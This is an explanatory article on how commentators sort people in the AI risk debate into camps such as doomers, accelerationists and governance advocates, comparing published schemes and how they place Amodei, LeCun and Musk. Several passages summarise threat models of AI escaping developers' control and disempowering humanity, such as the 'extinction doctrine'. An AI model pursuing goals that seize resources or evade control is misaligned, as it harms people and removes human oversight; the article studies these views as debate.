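# Camps in the AI risk debate: accelerationists, alarmists, profiteers and governance advocates, and whether sorting people this way helps

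## What these classifications are and where the labels came from

Journalists, scholars and campaigners often describe the public argument over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between camps, but individual people fit the camps badly. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a who's who written by the news agency AFP, presents Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as the best representative of the industry's "doomers". Yet Futurism reported that nearly 200 protesters from a group named Stop the AI Race stood outside his headquarters and demanded that he commit to a pause. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports a third view, from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who said the company was pursuing "regulatory capture" by scaring governments into rules that would favour it over its rivals.

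A typology is a scheme that sorts people or positions into a few named types. A camp is a group that a typology treats as sharing a view of AI, whether or not its members see themselves as a group. Four names cover many of the positions in this debate: accelerationist, alarmist (more often "doomer"), profiteer and governance advocate. Nobody seems to have published a typology with exactly these four. They combine words already in use, and the closest published typologies divide people differently. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), for instance, uses three "narrative groups", two of which are existential risk proponents and accelerationists.

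### What people mean by AI risk

AI risk, in its widest sense, is any serious harm that AI may cause, from biased decisions and lost jobs to human extinction. People who argue about "the risk" often have only one of these in mind. The open letter that brought the subject to wide public attention in March 2023 raised several at once. In the passage that Skeptic magazine quotes, the signatories asked about propaganda, the automation of jobs, "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and losing control of civilisation. A reader could accept the first two worries and think the others science fiction.

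The usual shorthand for the difference is "near-term" against "long-term" risk, or "AI ethics" against "AI safety". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to all of these terms. "Near-term" is inaccurate because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and it can also belittle the people who work on them by suggesting that they are short-sighted. "Long-term" is a poor description of loss of control over AI, which might do significant harm within a decade. And if "safety" refers only to extinction, it leaves out the harm a biased policing system does to the people it wrongly picks out. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), an early guide to Silicon Valley's AI factions, says that "AI safety" used to mean practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and only later came to include research on making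 AI systems obey their programmers and not seek power.

Existential risk is the narrower risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The second outcome matters because humanity could survive and still lose all say over what happens to it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers that asked about both outcomes together. He reports that more than half the respondents put at least a 10% chance on extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

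Most arguments that AI poses an existential risk concern systems more capable than those of 2023, when many of the labels took hold. ITPro Today defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is as smart and capable as a human. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, would outperform people at nearly everything. Neither term has an agreed test, so people can disagree about whether a given system is AGI.

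"P(doom)" is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The figure is often imprecise because people leave out the time span, the definition of doom and whether they are assuming that anyone builds AGI at all. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, asks about "p(doom|AGI)", the probability of doom given AGI, which can be a very different number. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives this century and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. Ignoring catastrophes from lesser systems, their p(doom) for the century is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, but their p(doom|AGI) is 20%. No particular figure marks the point where concern becomes alarmism. In a 2022 survey, machine-learning researchers estimated the chance that human inability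 to control AI would end humanity. Their median answer was also 10%, and readers may disagree about how alarming that is.

### Four things a label can describe

A label may describe what a person believes will happen, what they value, what policy they want, or what they stand to gain. Amodei has a public record on all four, but people who classify him tend to rely on just one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, is both enthusiastic and worried about AI. In an interview reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025), he described himself as among the most bullish people on how fast AI would improve and warned that its risks were "getting closer and closer". On values, he said he had learned the urgency of solving such problems from losing his father in 2006 to an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years.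 On policy, Anthropic's spokespeople pointed to his support for export controls and a national transparency standard for AI developers. He also stands to gain financially. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a potential market of $30 trillion.

That record is consistent, but sorting by belief puts Amodei in one camp and sorting by financial stake puts him in another. His place can also change over time. In the 2025 interview he said he got "very angry" when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. In September 2026 he published an essay that argued for slowing AI development. Anyone sorting by policy would have had to move him, although he had been saying for at least a year that the dangers were near.

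The word "doomer" adds to the confusion because people use it in at least three senses. ITPro Today's 2023 guide reserved it for those who had concluded that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out human life, and listed people who merely worked on AI safety separately. AFP's 2026 guide applies it to almost any prominent person who warns of grave danger. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines "doomerism" as the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, as thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He can therefore reject the label in the first and third senses while the press keeps applying it to him in the second, without either saying anything false.

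The four common labels correspond to different items on the list:

- "Accelerationist" describes a policy preference. An accelerationist holds that faster AI development is good and that slowing it is the greater danger.
- "Alarmist" describes a level of worry, and also passes judgement on it, since the word implies that the worry is excessive.
- "Profiteer" describes a motive. Critics apply it to people whose stated view of AI risk they think follows from financial interest.
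- "Governance advocate" describes a remedy: binding rules, testing or legal liability, whatever the advocate thinks about extinction.

The labels can overlap. Someone may worry a great deal about AI, want regulation and own shares in an AI company. Someone else may put the chance of extinction near zero but still want strict rules because of bias or surveillance. Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team, has argued before the European Parliament that development should slow because of present harm. The accelerationist and governance advocate labels are the hardest to combine, since both concern policy, but a person could favour rapid development with strict liability for any damage. People in nearly any camp can be accused of profiteering. AFP's guide says accelerationists "make their fortunes" on the technology's success, and reports their accusation that doomers are a front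 for companies hoping to crush rivals through regulation.

The labels also differ in whether the people they describe accept them. Some accelerationists call themselves that, while others prefer "techno-optimist". Most people whom opponents call alarmists or doomers say they work on AI safety. Hardly anyone claims to be a profiteer, and people accused of it describe themselves as founders, investors or, in Amodei's case, as someone trying to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete to build safer systems. "Governance advocate" is neutral enough for the people it describes to accept, though many would just say they work on AI policy.

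### From Cosmists to doomers

People were sorting each other into camps over superhuman AI well before it looked close. In August 1997 the computer scientist Hal Finney posted *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, an online summary of a *Wired* interview with Hugo de Garis, a researcher who was trying to build artificial brains. De Garis foresaw a struggle between Cosmists, who would want to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), and Terrans, who would not. Finney (1997) already found the label "Terrans" confusing.

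About a decade later de Garis set out the full scheme in *The Artilect War*, adding a third camp, the Cyborgs, who would turn themselves into artilects by adding components to their own brains. He expected the Terrans to lump the Cyborgs in with the Cosmists because they would see little difference between them. He compared the dispute to the one over who should own capital, and predicted that it would end in a war late in this century that killed billions of people. That forecast would make him a doomer by present usage, but he would also be something close to an accelerationist, because at the time he was directing a project to build an artificial brain in China.

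De Garis also tried to measure the split by asking audiences at the end of his talks to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. The result was usually between 60/40 and 40/60, which he took as a sign that the conflict would be even more bitter. Yet he added that most people, himself included, were highly ambivalent, awed by the machines and horrified by the prospect of war. This undercuts his inference, because a yes-or-no vote can divide ambivalent people as evenly as committed ones.

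The physicist Max Tegmark offered a milder scheme in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). ReadinGraphics' *Book Summary* lists his groups as digital utopians, techno-skeptics and the beneficial-AI movement. They differ over whether and when a technological form of life able to redesign itself will appear, and what it would mean for people. Roughly, the utopians expect and welcome it, the skeptics think it is too distant to worry about, and the beneficial-AI movement, where Tegmark placed himself, thinks it may well come this century and that a good outcome will take work. Tegmark therefore sorted people by their beliefs about the future, whereas de Garis had sorted them by what they wanted done. In an interview about the book, Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark said that what some people heard as "Luddite scaremongering" was "simply safety engineering".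 He called himself optimistic, with conditions, but nine years later AFP listed him among the doomers.

Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published the March 2023 letter, which called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, and some observers suggested that Musk wanted the pause so that his own planned laboratory could catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known proponent of the view that powerful AI would kill everyone, thought the letter was too weak. He called in *Time* for a worldwide shutdown, with air strikes on data centres if necessary. Other researchers objected that the letter overlooked harms that AI companies were already causing.

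In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a second document, a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it, as did Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The March letter asked for a particular policy, while the May statement said how serious the danger was and left the remedy open, so signatures on the two are evidence of different views. This difference also helps to explain why Altman and Amodei could sign the statement and not the letter.

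ITPro Today's guide, published between the two in April 2023, named AI safety, AGI believers, AI doomers and AI ethicists as its four factions, and did not yet include accelerationists. Lichtenberg traces the word "accelerationist" to Roger Zelazny's 1967 science-fiction novel *Lord of Light*. It became the name of a side in the AI debate through effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement that formed on social media in 2022. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research. Supporters of e/acc believe that unrestricted technological progress, above all in AI, will solve problems such as poverty and war. They call their opponents doomers or "decels", short for decelerationists.

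The investor Marc Andreessen took up the cause and published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. In it, as Prospect magazine recounts, he attacked "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" as expressions of a nihilistic wish for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". That put people who study biased algorithms on the same side as people who fear extinction, which many in both groups would not have expected. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres had meanwhile divided the debate differently. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of ideologies running from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They meant it as a criticism of ideas that both doomers and accelerationists draw on, but Andreessen embraced that label too.

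In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Prospect described the episode as an apparent debate between doomers on the board and accelerationists who opposed them, and many other outlets described it similarly. The board said publicly that it had dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with its members, and it didn't mention the speed of AI development. Some directors did take extinction risk seriously, so the two-camp story had some basis, but it was an interpretation. Coverage of the dismissal brought that interpretation to a very large audience.

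By September 2026 the labels were familiar in general news. AFP published a guide on the 15th that placed a cautious middle group between doomers and accelerationists. On the same day Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasted Amodei with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Soon afterwards, in India, Prasannarajan (2026) discussed Amodei's warnings under the title *Alarmist Intelligence*. Wider use had not made the labels more exact. Euronews' French edition translated "doomers" as *alarmistes* and its Portuguese edition as *céticos*, or sceptics, although Tegmark had used "skeptics" in 2017 for people who saw no cause for worry yet. Later that month McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, told American public-radio audiences that the dispute was "not a clash between two opposing sides" and offered a guide to a wider range of factions.

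## How published classifications draw their lines

Since 2023, journalists, scholars and campaigners have published at least nine schemes that divide the AI debate into groups. Six of them have three groups, but not the same three. The schemes share almost nothing except a place for people who fear that AI could end humanity. AFP's guide has no group for critics who prioritize present harms such as bias and surveillance, and a scheme from Harvard has none for big companies that say they are proceeding with care.

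Part of the reason is that the schemes sort different things. Some sort people, others sort texts, predictions or social circles, and a few sort arguments instead of camps.

### Sorting people

The security specialist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders sort people mainly by vocabulary in their *New York Times* essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023). They associate talk of "safety" with doomsayers, who worry that a superintelligent machine will escape control. They associate talk of ethics or integrity with reformers, who are concerned about racist policing systems, sexist hiring tools and traumatic, badly paid work for AI contractors. They associate talk of security with warriors, who fear terrorists armed with AI or an American defeat by China.

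Schneier and Sanders also mention a fourth vocabulary, economics, but don't assign it a faction. People motivated by money mostly end up among the warriors, an odd mixture that includes Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, who were then asking for some regulation, and the investor Reid Hoffman, who said the answer was to accelerate. Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers that AI is already doing harm, and they call the doomsayers' focus on extinction a misguided bet. They use well-known examples as evidence and don't count who uses which words.

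In *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Englander sorts experts by how they regard existential risk. Doomers think catastrophe is almost certain and often put its probability above 95%. Worriers think it is a real possibility. Dismissers think it should play no part in policy. Englander guesses that most people working on AGI safety or policy are worriers, and reports that their estimates run from less than 0.1% to more than 90%. With a range that wide, a reader learns little about someone from the label "worrier". Some worriers want to push ahead with AGI research because they think people can learn to control advanced systems only by working with them, while other worriers call that reckless.

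According to Englander, doomers usually have a theory as well as a number. They think intelligence has a "secret sauce" that a system either has or lacks, so an AI that acquires it will quickly outstrip people, and control methods that worked on weaker systems will fail. A commenter objected that Connor Leahy, one of the two doomers Englander names, is worried because he thinks the opposite, that no secret ingredient remains to be found and more data and computing power will be enough. Englander accepted the point and said there were two usual routes into the camp, which means its members can share a conclusion while disagreeing about the reasons for it.

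The dismissers have even less in common. Englander lists five reasons people dismiss the risk: AGI is far off, change will be gradual, control will be easy, the remedies are worse than the risk, or an AI takeover would not be a bad thing. The fourth covers both people who oppose government intervention on principle and people who say that talk of extinction distracts from current harms, two groups that would disagree about almost any AI law. Englander, who clearly takes the risk seriously, bases the scheme on personal impressions and calls it "very oversimplified".

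Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long argued that innovators should not need advance permission, uses four types: optimists, sceptics, realists and absolutists. The first two labels describe what a person expects, but "realist" and "absolutist" describe how sensibly a person holds an opinion, and few people would call themselves absolutists. *An AI Realist Manifesto* is worded with a similar bias. It contrasts doomers with "AI builders" and then recommends "a third more reasonable thing", which is the author's position.

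AFP's guide, as published by eNCA, also has a middle group. This cautious group consists of four companies, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, while the doomers and accelerationists are mostly named individuals. AFP gives no rule for membership and declares no side. McQue's public-radio guide from the same month divides the field into more groups.

### Sorting texts, predictions and social circles

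Oldenburg and Papyshev study texts rather than people because people are inconsistent. They chose one manifesto for each of their three groups. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents existential risk proponents, and Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" represents accelerationists. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, represents critical AI scholars, who put present harms first.

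Oldenburg and Papyshev compared texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR on the future each describes, the social order it favours, the role it gives to science and technology, and the room it leaves for human choice. MIRI foresees extinction unless governments halt or strictly limit AI development. Andreessen foresees abundance if governments stay out of the way. DAIR wants communities to shape technology and to be free to refuse it. The least obvious finding was about human choice. All three texts treat the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt the writer's own remedy.

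Because the two scholars chose the groups before reading the texts, their study can show how three prominent documents differ, but not that the debate has three sides. With only one text per group, it also can't distinguish what accelerationists think from what Andreessen thinks. Policy positions are hard to infer from the groups, too. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that critical scholarship can make governance look futile, and in the next sentence that it is pro-regulation and has informed the European Union's AI Act. They favour "pragmatic" governance, meaning rules that officials test and revise in light of observed effects. That would make them governance advocates, but their scheme has no group for that position.

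Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, classify predictions. They work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two London organisations that campaign on the danger of superintelligence, and Conjecture's co-founders include Leahy, Englander's example of a doomer. From published statements by experts they extract three doctrines:

- The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else. AI takes over AI research, so a small lead compounds, and the leader turns that lead into weapons that neutralise its rivals' defences cheaply.
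- The extinction doctrine accepts much of that forecast but denies that anyone will stay in control. The system's goals will need resources that people also need, and humanity will die out or permanently lose power.
- The replacement doctrine holds that AI will do much of the work people now do, perhaps nearly all of it, while states and markets survive in recognisable form.

The three groups come from two questions. The first is whether AI will become powerful enough to overturn the existing order. People who answer no are placed in replacement. People who answer yes are then divided by whether they think developers will be able to control it, with those who do in dominance and those who don't in extinction. The scheme therefore draws its finest distinctions among people who take superintelligence seriously, the group its creators are interested in. Everyone else is in replacement, which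 puts worries about deepfakes, addictive chatbots and unaccountable algorithms alongside Andreessen's argument that automation will create new jobs. Amadori and colleagues concede that replacement is the most mixed of their categories.

Harvard's *AI Triad* is more a conversation than a study. In November 2025 the Berkman Klein Center put an accelerationist, a safetyist and a skeptic on stage: Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute, Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. The centre presents itself as the host and backs none of the three camps. Its "skeptics" distrust stories of both salvation and doom and concentrate on how AI worsens inequality, so the word does not mean people who doubt that AI will advance much. With only one speaker per camp, the choice of speaker greatly affects how each camp appears, and accelerationism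 would probably have looked rather different if Andreessen had spoken instead of Crawford.

Justen (2026), in *A guide to the AI tribes*, is the only one to set out conditions for being a group at all. Members of a tribe see AI as more than a product or a day job, share core beliefs, feel some camaraderie, and have common infrastructure such as conferences, funders or online forums. The tribes that qualify are:

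- AI safety, which has a wing around Yudkowsky and another around the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.
- "Bluesky AI", which grew out of research on ethics and bias into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI.
- Effective accelerationism, now largely absorbed into the Tech Right.
- The Tech Right itself, which has influence in Donald Trump's White House.
- The MAGA base, Trump's populist supporters, who distrust large technology companies.

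The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", important in the way electricity was. Justen thinks this view is influential but leaves it out because nobody holds conferences or spends millions lobbying for it. The guide also omits China hawks, because people on opposite sides of most AI policies say their plan is the one that will beat China. Justen works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and discloses that Coefficient Giving, "a major player in this story", funds the center. That funding may have influenced the guide, though the guide does describe the AI safety tribe's feuds at some length.

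New tribes also form after a guide is published. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, Jasmine Sun, who follows Silicon Valley's AI factions, described the rise of "AI populists". They see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power, and they have shown their strength mostly in protests and votes against data centres. None of the schemes from 2023 has a group for them, although Justen's MAGA base and Bluesky AI groups each partly overlap with them.

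A few researchers don't sort people into camps. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares pairs of speakers, including Andreessen and Yudkowsky, and classifies each of their disagreements by type, such as facts, forecasts, causes or values. Its analysis of existential risk covers 19,499 disagreements. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an earlier study that divided AI news into four narratives (existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks), then maps debates that cut across them. This approach works better for people who don't fit neatly into one camp, such as someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about one thing and Andreessen about another, but it doesn't show newspaper readers who is on which side.

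| Scheme | What it sorts | Basis for the division | Groups | Evidence | Makers' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders | People | Vocabulary and main worry | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors | Well-known examples | Close to the reformers |
| Englander | Experts | How seriously they take existential risk | Doomers, worriers, dismissers | Personal impressions | Takes existential risk seriously |
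| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Texts | View of risk, then four dimensions | Existential risk proponents, accelerationists, critical AI scholars | One manifesto per group | Pragmatists, outside all three |
| Amadori and colleagues | Predictions | How powerful AI becomes and who controls it | Dominance, extinction, replacement | Experts' published statements | Campaign on extinction risk |
| Berkman Klein Center | Schools of thought | Main hope or fear | Accelerationists, safetyists, skeptics | One speaker per group | Host |
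| Justen | Communities | Shared beliefs and institutions | AI safety, Bluesky AI, e/acc, Tech Right, MAGA base | History and examples | Works for a centre funded by an AI safety donor |
| eNCA (AFP) | People and companies | Attitude to danger and speed | Doomers, accelerationists, cautious companies | News reporting | None declared |

### How two questions make four camps

Many of these groups can be reconstructed by asking whether superhuman AI will arrive soon and whether AI is likely to do serious harm of any kind. These two yes-or-no questions give four combinations of answers.

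| | Serious harm likely | Serious harm unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| **Superhuman AI soon** | People who fear extinction | Accelerationists |
| **No superhuman AI soon** | Present-harm critics | People who expect an ordinary, useful technology |

The bottom-right cell, for people who expect neither great benefits nor disasters from AI, is the easiest to overlook. They have little reason to write manifestos or sign open letters, so a classification based on public statements will include few of them. Justen's treatment of "normal technology" fits this pattern, although Narayanan and Kapoor take AI's risks seriously and belong near the border with the present-harm critics.

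If a journalist drops the question about timing and asks only who is worried, the two rows merge, leaving a worried column and an unworried one. The unworried column groups accelerationists, who expect superhuman machines to bring abundance, with people who think the machines won't amount to much. The politics newsletter Slow Boring argues that the sceptics are far more common. It says most "anti-doomers" are sceptical of AI, some so sceptical that they expect an AI bubble to burst, and only a handful long for superhuman successors. If that is right, calling everyone outside the doom camp an optimist mislabels most of them. The worried column groups people who fear extinction with people who fear biased software, much as Andreessen's manifesto did.

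The four-cell table leaves out the question of what to do about AI. Yudkowsky and Amodei both belong in the top-left cell, but Yudkowsky wants a worldwide shutdown and Amodei runs a company that builds the most advanced systems it can. A third question, such as whether companies should keep building, would separate them and bring the number of cells to eight. *AI speculation* uses five axes: whether AI is good or bad for humanity, how near AGI is, how fast it would improve itself, whether control should be centralised, and whether human beings, living things in general or God should come first. If the first four allow two answers each and the last allows three, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 possible camps.

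Forty-eight camps are too many for a useful guide, and many of them may be nearly empty. If people who think AGI is close also tend to think it dangerous and to want central control, a few groups would describe the debate fairly well. Survey researchers use statistics to test which answers go together, but none of the schemes in the comparison table includes such a test. Their makers chose the axes, and that choice determined how many groups there could be.

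A yes-or-no question also needs a threshold. Amadori and colleagues list Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 10–25%, including intentional misuse. He stays with Yudkowsky if "likely" means a risk that nobody would accept when boarding an aeroplane, but moves to the top-right cell, with the accelerationists, if it means more likely than not.

### Placing Dario Amodei

AFP's guide classes Amodei as a doomer, but it notes that critics call his stance hypocritical because his company keeps producing cutting-edge AI. Other schemes differ in how they classify people who both warn about AI and build it.

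Schneier and Sanders don't mention him. By their vocabulary test he is a doomsayer, because he talks constantly about safety, and they allow for people like him by noting that many in that faction are "proceeding full steam ahead in developing A.I." But he has also campaigned for export controls on advanced chips and argued that democracies must stay ahead of their rivals, which is how warriors talk. Readers who saw only his essays on China would put him in a different faction from those who saw only his essays on safety.

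Amodei fits fairly easily among the worriers in Englander's scheme, since his estimate of 10–25% is far from the doomers' near-certainty. When a commenter asked who could worry about AI and still think pushing ahead was good, the replies suggested Altman and a fair number of people at the top laboratories, "especially Anthropic". Englander's middle group accommodates Amodei's apparent contradiction because it is broad enough to include nearly any position.

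Oldenburg and Papyshev's method would need a text by Amodei. His view of the risk puts him with the existential risk proponents, but the document that represents them says AI laboratories are not taking the problem seriously, and he runs one of those laboratories. His hopes for the future, which include cures for most diseases, are closer to Andreessen's. The Berkman Klein Center's triad is also hard to apply to him. He would probably belong with the safetyists, but its description of accelerationists as people who see AI as a force for human progress fits him too.

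Amadori and colleagues cite Dario Amodei in support of all three doctrines. For dominance, they cite his writing about export controls and a lead for democratic countries. For extinction, they cite his probability of catastrophe and his signature on the May 2023 statement. For replacement, they name him and Altman as people who "can be considered to embody" the doctrine, because their essays describe AI automating most jobs and speeding up science without overturning the world order. They use one of Amodei's essays, *Machines of Loving Grace*, as evidence for both dominance and replacement. Even a single text does not always fit one category, so the scheme works better for sorting sentences than authors. Amadori and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that many experts hedge between doctrines.

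Justen places Anthropic within the AI safety tribe and calls it a "flashpoint" there. People close to Yudkowsky see the company as a hypocrite advancing a dangerous technology. People close to Coefficient Giving tend to see a cautious developer that can do frontier research, set standards its competitors feel pressure to match, and warn governments if something goes wrong. Accelerationists accuse it of regulatory capture. Of all the schemes, this one is probably the most informative about Amodei, because it records who disagrees with him and why instead of trying to deduce his camp from his beliefs.

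Each of the four common labels can therefore describe Amodei. He counts as an alarmist under AFP's guide, a governance advocate because he supports regulation, and a profiteer by Sacks's accusation. "Accelerationist" fits least well because, although Anthropic has helped speed up the field, that is not what Amodei says he wants.

### Placing Yann LeCun and Elon Musk

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, looks much easier to classify. Amadori and colleagues put him in their replacement category, name him among the experts who fit their categories "relatively cleanly", and list his probability of doom as 0%. Englander calls him a dismisser, and *An AI Realist Manifesto* calls him a builder. AFP mentions him at the end of its section on accelerationists, as someone who has spent years calling fears of existential danger overblown.

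The schemes consistently describe him as unafraid of extinction, but they give different reasons. Englander attributes to him the view that controlling AI will be easy. Amadori and colleagues cite him mainly for the view that progress will be slower than others expect, because larger versions of current systems won't reach AGI. A breakthrough that made AGI look close would undermine only the second view. His doubts about current systems put him at the bottom right of the four-cell table, away from the accelerationists with whom AFP lists him. He is a sceptic in the everyday sense, but he fits poorly under "skeptic" in Harvard's triad, where the word refers to people like Kak. He doesn't fit naturally into any of Schneier and Sanders's groups, because he neither fears superintelligence nor focuses mainly on present injustice or national security.

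Most of the schemes that mention Elon Musk class him as a doomer. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), one of the first press guides, introduces him as a signatory of the pause letter. Amadori and colleagues cite the same signature under extinction, along with his forecast of AI that outthinks all of humanity. AFP mentions him in its section on doomers as an early OpenAI investor who feared what Google would do with the technology. *An AI Realist Manifesto* also calls him a prominent doomer but notes that he kept founding AI companies. Classifying him by conduct would put him with the builders, and the suspicion ITPro Today reported about his motives for backing the pause would, if correct, make him a profiteer.

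Schneier and Sanders classify Musk as a doomer on different evidence. They cite his reported wish for the gifted to have more children, his reported support for limiting the vote to parents, and his hope of settling Mars, all of which they connect to longtermism. When Schneier reposted the essay on his site as *AI Risks* (2023), a reader asked what Musk's ideas on unrelated subjects had to do with AI risk, and suspected an attempt to discredit the concern by association. The reader had a point, since the letter about AI that Musk had signed six months earlier would have been better evidence for the same classification.

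### What agreement between classifiers would look like

If camps are real features of the debate, two people who apply the same scheme separately should usually put the same person in the same camp. Researchers who classify texts routinely check for this kind of agreement. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), two of the authors used a shared coding guide to independently label sentences in American companies' annual filings by the type of AI risk described. They agreed 90% of the time on legal risks, 82% on competitive risks, 95.5% on reputational risks and 93% on societal risks.

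Raw percentages can flatter a scheme, because two coders who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time without reading carefully. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In the study of company filings, raw agreement was higher for reputational risks than for legal risks, but kappa was lower, at 0.75 compared with 0.80. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives about 82% for reputational risks and 50% for legal ones, so chance could account for much of the 95.5% raw agreement on reputational risks. The same problem would arise in classifying people as doomers. If 90 of 100 public figures plainly don't expect extinction, two journalists could agree about nearly everyone on the list and still have different ideas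 of what a doomer is.

None of the schemes in the comparison table reports such a test of agreement between coders. One would be easy to run, with a written rule for each camp and a list of people that included more than the famous extremes. The coders, ideally from different camps, would all read the same dated statements and could answer "none" or "more than one". They would probably agree readily on LeCun and Yudkowsky, but not on Amodei. *Why They Disagree* does track its difficult cases. Of its 19,499 divergences over existential risk, 19 received two substantive types, and the paper checks whether leaving them out affects the results. This is a check on ambiguity rather than on agreement between coders, but the camp schemes publish nothing comparable.

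Because the schemes use different labels, a simple way to compare them is to take pairs of people and check whether each scheme puts them together or apart. AFP, Amadori and colleagues, and *An AI Realist Manifesto* all separate LeCun and Musk. The schemes disagree about Amodei and Altman. AFP calls Amodei a doomer and puts Altman's company in the cautious middle, while Amadori and colleagues name both men as examples of the replacement doctrine. Altman is also a warrior to Schneier and Sanders, a builder in *An AI Realist Manifesto* and, to one of Englander's commenters, arguably a worrier who wants to press on. Some of these labels are compatible, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of him depending on which it was.

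## Accelerationists and alarmists: the two opposed cases

Accelerationists fear holding back a technology that could cure diseases and make everyone richer, while the people they call alarmists fear a catastrophe from building a machine that nobody can control. Each side's argument has several steps, and a reader can accept one without accepting the next.

### The case for speed

The accelerationists' strongest argument is that delay kills people. Marc Andreessen writes in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about 6 million more deaths. Dario Amodei makes a similar point when he talks about his father's illness, though he is not an accelerationist.

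One can accept all of this and still favour delay, because extinction would kill far more people than delay would. Suppose, generously, that AI would end all death on the day it arrived, so that a year's delay meant 60 million deaths. Extinction would mean about 8.2 billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. An accelerationist's best answer is that delay might not cut the risk at all, because a year helps only if somebody uses it to make AI safer and no reckless competitor uses it to catch up.

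Andreessen also argues that everything good follows from growth and that only technology can supply growth without limit, as Oldenburg and Papyshev recount. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect that once machines can do every economically valuable task better than people, output could grow by 20–30% a year, doubling roughly every three or four years. They ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for that growth. With what they consider a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would give up a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might refuse to build such machines if some risk remained.

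Growiec and Prettner's result depends on whether there is a limit to how much wealth can improve life. Suppose unlimited wealth could make life at most 10% better, and count extinction as zero. A gamble on that wealth with a 9% chance of extinction then roughly breaks even, since 0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1, and the planner should refuse anything riskier. If wellbeing can rise without limit, a large enough gain in wealth justifies almost any risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner find that only this assumption can overturn their conclusion, and that even then the planner would pay a lot for safety. A billionaire probably doesn't enjoy life a thousand times as much as a millionaire, so the argument from wealth looks weaker than the argument from lives.

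People also disagree about who would get the money. Andreessen trusts markets to spread it. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose work appears in Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, argue that wages could fall towards the cost of running the machines. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the company Mechanize to automate all human labour, accepts that wages might collapse but thinks dividends, rents and welfare payments would keep people out of poverty. His answer would require governments to redistribute money on a huge scale, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's wish that they not interfere.

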